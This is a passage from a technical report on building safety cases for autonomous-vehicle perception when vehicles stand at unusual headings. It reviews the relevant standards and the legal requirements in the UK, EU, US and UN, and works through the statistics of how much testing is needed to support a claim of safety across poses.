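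The developer can reply that a detector's output doesn't depend on why a vehicle is in a given pose, so the safety team should treat a deliberately chosen pose like any other. That works well for finding and repairing failures, but not for estimating how often they will happen, because the team can't tell from traffic data how often someone will stage one.

Security methods could help with this part. One approach in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment it requires. A pose attack needs little equipment beyond a truck, but finding a reliable pose may take expertise and either a copy of the software or many trials with a real car. The developer could use such a rating to rank the threat against others, though it would not give a probability.

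Ramming, which society leaves mostly to criminal law, is a weak comparison for a developer to make with a pose attack, because human drivers can nearly always get past a badly parked truck, even if someone parked it that way on purpose.

### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Where pose failures weaken a safety case depends on the safety standard, and British law uses two. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government must frame its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them.

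If safety is measured by the total number of crashes, the developer has a strong case. Human drivers crash because they fall asleep, drink or look at their phones. A robotaxi that avoids those crashes could make the roads safer even if it had a rare weakness with turned trucks.

The safety case is much weaker if the self-driving system has to match a careful human driver in each situation. A careful driver will almost never hit a truck in plain view just because it is standing at an odd angle. A passenger injured when a self-driving car does would probably not be satisfied to hear that the fleet is safer on average.

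The new UN rules expect a self-driving system to prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security products. It is hard to call a pose failure unforeseeable once researchers have published it or a car has crashed because of it.

A developer who searches for failing poses and leaves some unrepaired may look worse than one who never searched, which could discourage developers from searching. The Assurance 2.0 rule on defeaters reduces this disincentive only if the reviewer also treats a missing search as a defeater.

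### Which standard covers a truck parked at an angle?

Suppose an attacker legally parks an ordinary, unaltered truck at an angle the detector handles badly. The table shows how far the main standards apply to this case. AMLAS is a published method, not a standard.

| Standard or method | Subject | Does it cover the truck? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Probably not, because nothing has malfunctioned |
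| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Yes, this is the best fit |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity | Doubtful, because the attacker never touches the electronics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Partly, through the training data and the model |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Yes, if the developer treats pose as a hazard |
| AMLAS | Safety cases for machine-learning components | Partly, for the detector but not the whole car |

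ISO 26262 requires developers to make a safety argument, and MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) describes an industry group's work to extend such arguments to highly automated vehicles. If a detector meets its specification and runs on working hardware but still fails, the problem is a weak specification, though one could call bad training a design fault, which would bring it under ISO 26262.

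ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers pose failures. It separates a weakness in the system from the triggering condition that turns the weakness into a hazard. Here the weakness is poor detection of turned trucks, and the triggering condition is the truck's pose. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and also look for unknown ones. This applies no matter who parked the truck. However, engineers commonly judge a scenario's risk partly by how often drivers encounter it, and they have no such figure for a pose someone chose deliberately.

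ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns the cause of the weakness. According to Chen and colleagues' review of the standards, it deals with the quality and coverage of training and test data, hazards specific to AI, and monitoring during use. A reviewer applying it could ask how many turned vehicles the training data contain and how the developer has made up for any shortage.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, takes one machine-learning component through six stages: defining its safety role, setting requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. An engineer could include yaw as a variable in the requirements and carry it through every later stage. Chen and colleagues point out that the method relies on manual work, concentrates on development and does not fully address systems that adapt while in use.

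UL 4600 applies to the safety case as a whole. It lists many topics that the developer must address or explain leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum recall. Its value for pose depends on how hard the assessor presses the developer on the subject.

The legal, unmodified truck falls under ISO 21448, which covers physical scenes that trigger a failure. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, applies when a person is trying to cause the failure. A developer could cover both by keeping the pose in the ISO 21448 analysis and using the security team's method to judge how feasible the attack is.

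### Where does the law require a safety case?

As of early December 2026, California law requires a safety case for driverless cars, and the European Union requires a close equivalent. The UN has agreed on a worldwide requirement, but it is not yet in force.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). One is a global technical regulation. Its draft required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly, but countries in the underlying agreement are expected to start adopting some or all of it into their own law, or to explain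 in writing why they can't.

The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months of the July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), so it can't enter into force until the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules rely more on safety management, the developer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits pose, which no fixed list of test scenes could cover, but it also means that an approval authority may never consider pose unless the developer or an assessor raises it. The details are still unsettled. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions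 with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

EU law already calls for something close to a safety case. Under Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers must provide documentation "demonstrating that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks" (EUR-Lex). The regulation also provides criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, but whether a truck at an odd angle counts as a "relevant" scenario is a matter of judgement.

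In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires that a vehicle be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally", according to the government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*. This test does not mention a safety case, and the government still has to consult on the details of authorisation. Its consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on September 9, 2026, and the Act is expected to take full effect in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

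The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026, but under US law any resulting standard must be "stated in objective terms". A safety case fits that requirement poorly because competent reviewers can disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that a safety case requirement would make a federal standard "like no other". NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases.

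Two bills in Congress would go further:

- The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, including hazard analyses and a cybersecurity plan, according to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Tying the case to a version makes sense for pose, because a retrained detector may fail at different angles. A House panel advanced the bill in February, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports.
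- The BUILD America 250 Act passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It would require safety cases for automated commercial vehicles such as heavy trucks, but Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that it leaves out most robotaxis.

Without waiting for Congress, California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced new autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies applying for a permit must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, which the department reviews and may discuss with outside experts, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A company needs a modified permit and must submit more safety case documents for any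 of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### What have developers published?

Developers have published the structure of their safety cases but little of the evidence. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released a framework in 2021. It divides its main claim, that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, into claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Another truck parked at a chosen angle could come under "proficient", which concerns normal driving, or "resilient", which includes foreseeable misuse.

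*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 Waymo paper, describes the company's approach to showing the absence of unreasonable risk. The approach groups hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. A pose failure would mostly be a hazard of driving behaviour.

The Assurance 2.0 paper by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues divides a safety case into requirements, testing and use after deployment, and examines each stage under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. It offers a template for finding missing claims and defeaters, and illustrates it with a case study of end-to-end driving. One of its seven authors is from Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models.

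None of these publications reports how well a company's detector performs at different vehicle headings, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has tested for pose failures. Developers have a fair reason to keep a list of failing poses private, since it would help an attacker. They could still publish how they searched for failures and how many they repaired, and show the list to a regulator and its outside experts.

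## What evidence would support a claim of safety across poses?

A developer who claims safety across poses has to state the range of poses and a limit that holds throughout it, not just on average. For stationary vehicles, the claim might read:

> On dry roads at up to 72 km/h, the car detects any stationary car or truck in its path from at least 54 metres away, whatever the vehicle's yaw. It places the vehicle's nearest edge no more than 1 metre too far ahead and no more than 0.3 metres too far to the side. It does so in at least 99% of approaches in every range of yaw, distance and lateral position.

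The 99% applies to each range separately. The claim leaves out moving vehicles, such as the pickup in Phoenix, because the self-driving car also has to predict where they will go.

### Working out the limits from the driving task

With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needs 43 metres to stop from 72 km/h. If its tracker waits for five frames to confirm a new object, at 20 frames a second, the car travels another 5 metres. A 4-metre gap at standstill and the permitted 1-metre error bring the total to about 53 metres, which the claim rounds up:

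$$d_{req} = v\,(t_c + t) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + g + e$$

Here $t_c$ is the time to confirm the object, $t$ the braking delay, $g$ the gap and $e$ the permitted error. If a wet road limits braking to 3.4 m/s², the required distance rises to 79 metres.

The sideways limit comes from the clearance the planner leaves. Suppose the car passes a truck with 0.5 metres to spare and its steering can be off by 0.2 metres. That leaves an allowance of 0.3 metres for perception errors, including errors in the truck's estimated heading. If a truck of length $L$ is roughly parallel to the lane, a heading error of $\Delta\theta$ shifts its estimated corners sideways by about $(L/2)\sin\Delta\theta$. For an 8-metre truck, a 2° error shifts them by 0.14 metres, nearly half of the allowance.

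*Perception Simplex* (2022) lists only two facts a car needs about an obstacle to avoid hitting it: its distance, within a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The list omits the obstacle's class and full dimensions, so a LiDAR check that does not classify obstacles could help support a claim of safety across poses.

*CODEI* (2025) offers a more general method. It samples the configurations that other objects could take during a driving task, works out which would lead to a collision, and requires the perception system to detect all of those. These requirements depend on the planner. Pham and colleagues also tested a planner that warns when a collision is 4 seconds away. At 72 km/h, the warning for a stationary truck is due at 80 metres, so detecting the truck at 54 metres would be too late.

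Average precision reflects none of these limits. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each missed object. For a stationary object at distance $R$, a speed $v$ and a reaction time $t$, the required braking is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

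With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 72 km/h that does not detect a truck until it is 40 metres away has to brake at 5.9 m/s² to stop before reaching it. If it detects the truck at 30 metres, it has to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is more than the 6 m/s² assumed here.

This measure can favour a different detector. On nuScenes, a camera and LiDAR detector called BEVFusion produced about a tenth as many phantom cars as a LiDAR system called AB3DMOT (3,440 compared with 36,239), but it missed more cars that would have required braking of at least 4 m/s² (919 compared with 696). The method overcounts these misses because it ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars were outside the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measure for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety.

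### From missed frames to a crash rate

A safety case also has to connect the detector's errors to crashes. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do this by splitting the probability of a crash into three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(S)\; P(M \mid S)\; P(C \mid S, M)$$

$S$ is a situation in which an error could be dangerous, $M$ is a harmful pattern of errors, and $C$ is the resulting crash. In the example, a car with a LiDAR detector that processes 10 frames a second approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. Losing five frames of braking could cause a crash, and the tracker can bridge nine missed frames, so for that to happen the detector has to miss at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach.

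The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used an upper limit of 6.7%, which makes the chance of 14 or more misses about 1 in 87,000. The observed rate in crowded scenes was lower, at 4.5%, but with only 67 frames the upper limit was 11%, which makes the chance about 1 in 490. Crowded scenes made up about 4% of the data but contributed 89% of the estimated risk. Rare poses would cause the same problem, because a developer with few examples has to assume a high miss rate.

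The calculation treats misses in different frames as independent. Salay and colleagues warn that this is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in one frame will probably keep missing it. Their combined estimate is that 1 approach in 10,000 contains enough misses to be hazardous. If 1 stopped vehicle in 100 were in a pose the detector always missed, the true figure would be at least 100 times higher. The nine-frame allowance would not help with a vehicle the detector never found.

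Other methods start from the acceptable crash rate. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates perception's allowable failure rate from a target failure rate for the whole car and the chance of a dangerous situation at each speed. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) splits the risk into how often obstacles appear and how often perception misses them, so a weaker detector is acceptable where obstacles are rarer.

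Both approaches must account for pose. A truck standing across a lane is more dangerous than one parked along it, and a detector trained on ordinary traffic may also be more likely to miss it, in which case multiplying the average danger by the average miss rate would understate the risk. An attacker can also create the dangerous situation at will, so for attacks the developer should set $P(S)$ to 1 and rely on the other two factors.

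### How many tests would it take?

If a system fails independently with probability $p$ in each test, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a failure rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to 473.

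Now divide the poses into 72 yaw ranges of 5°, eight ranges for the distance at which the vehicle comes into view, and five lateral positions. That makes

$$72 \times 8 \times 5 = 2{,}880 \text{ cells} \qquad 2{,}880 \times 300 = 864{,}000 \text{ tests}$$

If each track test took ten minutes, the programme would have to run day and night for 16 years to cover one vehicle model in one kind of light. Covering ten models in three kinds of light would take 26 million tests.

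Even 864,000 tests would not fully support the claim. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so on average as many as 144 of the 2,880 could be wrong. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) points out that an argument relying on several results has to divide the permitted error probability by the number of results. The developer would need about 1,091 tests in each cell, or 3.1 million in total, to have 95% confidence in all 2,880 cells together.

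A 1% limit for a cell also applies only to the average over the poses inside it. A region where detection always fails could span about a fifth of the cell's range in each of yaw, distance and lateral position and still make up only 1% of its volume. That region would be about 1° wide in yaw, and an attacker might manage to park within it after a few attempts.

A test here means one complete approach rather than one frame, because consecutive frames show almost the same view. The nuScenes validation set, for example, has 6,019 labelled frames but only 150 recorded scenes. Patel and Jung tested whether LiDAR detectors that kept false detections below a set limit in one condition also did so in another, such as at long range or in rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 were conclusive when they treated frames as independent, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings. For a 1% limit, they calculate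 that a developer needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold for discarding doubtful detections and 368 to test it.

Their results also show how a detector can meet a target without being useful. In the frame-based tests, the thresholds that met the 1% limit in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, for missed objects.

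### Reducing the number of tests

Interpolation means testing some cells and estimating the rest. Testing every second yaw and distance range and three of the five lateral positions leaves 432 cells, which require about 130,000 tests. Interpolation is reliable only if performance changes smoothly between the tested poses, but the classifiers in the rotated-photograph experiments could fail at one angle, work at the next and fail again.

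A known limit on how fast the detector's confidence changes with heading would justify interpolating between tested headings. Suppose confidence can't change by more than 0.05 per degree and the detector is tested every 5°. Every heading is then within 2.5° of a tested one, so confidence can be at most 0.125 lower than at the nearest test. A score of at least 0.625 at every tested heading would therefore guarantee at least 0.5 at all headings. Such a limit is hard to prove, and Huang and colleagues managed it only for smoothed detectors and under narrow conditions.

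Targeted search uses fewer tests by concentrating on poses that are likely to fail. It is the best way to disprove a claim of safety, but a search that finds no failures does not prove the claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen poses cause no failure, the rule of three puts the share of poses that fail at no more than about 0.1%. The rule does not apply to a targeted search, because its poses are not a random sample, and another search method might still find a failure. A developer can check whether the search finds a failing pose planted in a copy of the detector. Setting aside part of the test budget for random poses is also worthwhile, because they provide a valid bound if the search finds no failures.

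Simulation makes each test faster. At ten seconds per simulated approach, 864,000 approaches take 100 days on one computer or one day on 100 computers. Using the results as evidence assumes that the detector fails at the same poses with simulated sensor data as with real data.

### Do simulated sensors cause the same failures?

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which wastes engineers' time. False confidence is much worse for a safety claim. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes both errors. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measure, such as the car's behaviour as well as the match between simulated and real sensor data.

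Evidence from simulation needs more than a close visual match to real images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), tests whether a network uses the same parts of a real image and its simulated copy. The method makes small changes to each image until the network's output shifts by a set amount, then compares where those changes fall. Across ten image generators and three networks, neither visual similarity nor agreement between the outputs reliably predicted whether the network had used the same parts of both images. A network could therefore correctly detect a simulated truck for the wrong reason, for example because the truck's edges are unnaturally sharp. The networks tested either steered the vehicle or marked out roads and lanes, so the result for vehicle detectors may differ.

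*DriveE2E* (2025) tested vehicle detection by comparing BEVFormer's results on simulated data and on nuScenes. Differences in the sensor data caused most of the performance gap. Similar gaps appear between real datasets from different cars, so a developer has to validate the simulator for the sensors on the car being assessed.

One solution is mixed reality, which uses a real car and adds only some virtual elements. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), mixed reality raised the similarity between test images and real ones from 0.21 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is identical, and cut the LiDAR error by more than 60%. But the typical operating range was only 40 to 120 centimetres, so these results are weak evidence about a truck 54 metres away.

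For pose, the most useful check would be to park real vehicles at many headings and distances, recreate the scenes in the simulator, and compare which poses cause the detector to fail in each. Matching average recall would not be enough, because the simulator could produce the same number of failures at different headings. Even if it reproduced all of 60 real failures, it could still miss up to 5% of such failures, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. A good detector may not fail 60 times on a track, so the developer might have to test older versions of it as well to get enough failures.

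### Comparing the kinds of evidence

No single test answers both how often traffic will cause a failure and whether an attacker can cause one on purpose.

| Evidence | What it can show | Failures by chance | Poses chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | Miss rate in ordinary traffic | Partly, because rare poses hardly affect it | No |
| Recall by pose cell | Miss rate in each range of poses | Yes, with data on how often each range occurs | Partly, because an attacker can pick the worst pose in a cell |
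| Worst case found by search | That a particular pose fails | Not how often it occurs | Yes if it finds a failure, weakly if it doesn't |
| Certified bound | Minimum performance over a whole range | Yes, within its assumptions | Yes, within its assumptions |
| Closed-loop test | Whether the error leads to a crash | Yes, with poses sampled from traffic | Yes, with the worst poses from a search |
| Track test with real vehicles | Whether the result holds for real sensors and brakes | Only for a few poses | Yes, for the poses tested |
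| Fleet data | How often poses and failures occur on the road | Yes, if the fleet can recognise its misses | Very little |

These kinds of evidence are most useful in combination. A developer could search the whole range of poses in simulation, run the worst ones in closed-loop tests, and then repeat the most dangerous on a track. The track tests should also include some randomly chosen poses, because testing only the simulated failures would expose false alarms but not real failures that did not appear in simulation.

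A crash during a track test would damage the vehicles, so testers can use a soft dummy target, but foam may reflect laser pulses differently from metal and glass. They can instead park a real truck beside the test path, which tests whether the sensors detect it but not whether the car brakes.

Fleet data are the only direct evidence of how often unusual poses occur. If a pose turns up once in 10,000 encounters, collecting 300 examples takes about 3 million encounters, which would take three days for the fleet described earlier, with its million encounters a day. But if 50 cars pass the same badly parked truck, those encounters are closer to one independent test than to 50. The developer also needs some other way to know that a vehicle was there, such as later frames or a slower detector that processes the recordings. If that detector misses the same vehicles, those failures will not appear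 in the data.

For the rarest outcomes, even a fleet takes a long time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the minimum distance without a fatal accident as

$$N \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p_{tol}}$$

where $p_{tol}$ is the tolerable probability of a fatal accident per kilometre and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With $\alpha$ at 5%, this is the rule of three again. Lambertenghi and colleagues put the distance needed to match human drivers' fatality rate at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

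### Estimating performance by situation

Fleet data become more useful when engineers sort them by situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a method for this in *CUBICS*. It divides the operational design domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, keeps a separate estimate for each combination, and then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the default estimate is

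$$E = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

so a situation with no data starts at 50% and moves towards the observed rate as evidence comes in.

On the BDD100K driving dataset, an image detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS estimates recall in those conditions at 25%, with high uncertainty. The overall figure barely reflects this weakness because those 22 people were among more than 24,000.

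Herd and colleagues did not use vehicle pose as a condition, but a developer could. The developer should interpret the estimate cautiously where data is scarce. If a detector finds all ten vehicles in a rare yaw range, the formula gives a recall of 92%, but the true recall could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. A safety case should use the lower figure.

Sorting by yaw also requires a reliable record of each vehicle's heading. If the detector supplies the heading, a turned truck recorded as facing along the lane will count towards the wrong cell, and a missed truck will not count at all. Herd and colleagues tested a similar problem by relabelling clear-day results as foggy, and even a small share of wrong labels made the foggy estimate noticeably too optimistic.

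Adding yaw, distance and lateral position to weather and light would leave most cells with almost no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations, but this again assumes that perception performs similarly at neighbouring poses. They also acknowledge that the overall estimate does not account for adversarial conditions or for any situation that nobody included. Weighting cells by frequency is right for ordinary traffic, but a claim of safety against an attacker depends on the estimate for the worst cell.

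### Linking confidence on the road to the safety case

A car could use these estimates while driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects parts of a safety case to a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network combines current conditions, such as rain, light and speed, with the quality of the training data and the detector's uncertainty. As conditions change, it updates the confidence in each part of the safety case. The paper presents a proof of concept for automated valet parking.

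The car could respond to low confidence by slowing down. At 54 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it needs only 26 metres to stop instead of 43, so it could still stop in time if it detected vehicles later than the claim requires.

Weather works better than pose as an input, because a car can measure rain without detecting the truck ahead. Pose could be an input only for vehicles that some sensor or check has already found. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor based on Salay and colleagues' stopped-vehicle case. The monitor focuses on missed vehicles in a region of interest, which at least limits the alarms to misses that could matter.

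### What has to be repeated after an update?

Retraining can change which poses a detector fails on, so test results for one version are only weak evidence about the next. Salay and colleagues designed their safety case to limit the work of updating it after retraining. The hazards, the structure of the argument and the test data stay the same, and only the claims about how often the detector misses a frame need new results. The rest of the calculation then updates automatically.

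Checking the overall miss rate after each update is probably not enough for pose. The calculation also relies on an assumption about how misses cluster, and retraining could change the clustering even if the overall miss rate improves. The developer should therefore also measure how long misses last at each pose.

Field data from an earlier version of a detector can make the new version look safer than it is. CUBICS weights all past evidence equally, and Herd and colleagues warn that this can produce overconfident estimates when performance changes. The simplest remedy is to start a new count for each version, or to rerun the new detector on the old recordings.

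The list of unusual poses may need updating too. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a rare case by how little similar data the training set contains. By this definition, a truck at 40° stops being rare once the developer adds enough examples. The detector may still fail on the truck, so the pose should stay in the tests.

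A developer who trains on the failures from one round of tests can't use the same scenes as independent evidence in the next. The developer can still use the old failures to check that a repair worked, but needs new random poses for a new bound and has to search the whole range of poses again. The simulations could take a day on 100 computers. Track tests are slower, so the developer might repeat them only at the worst poses from the new search and a small random sample of the others.
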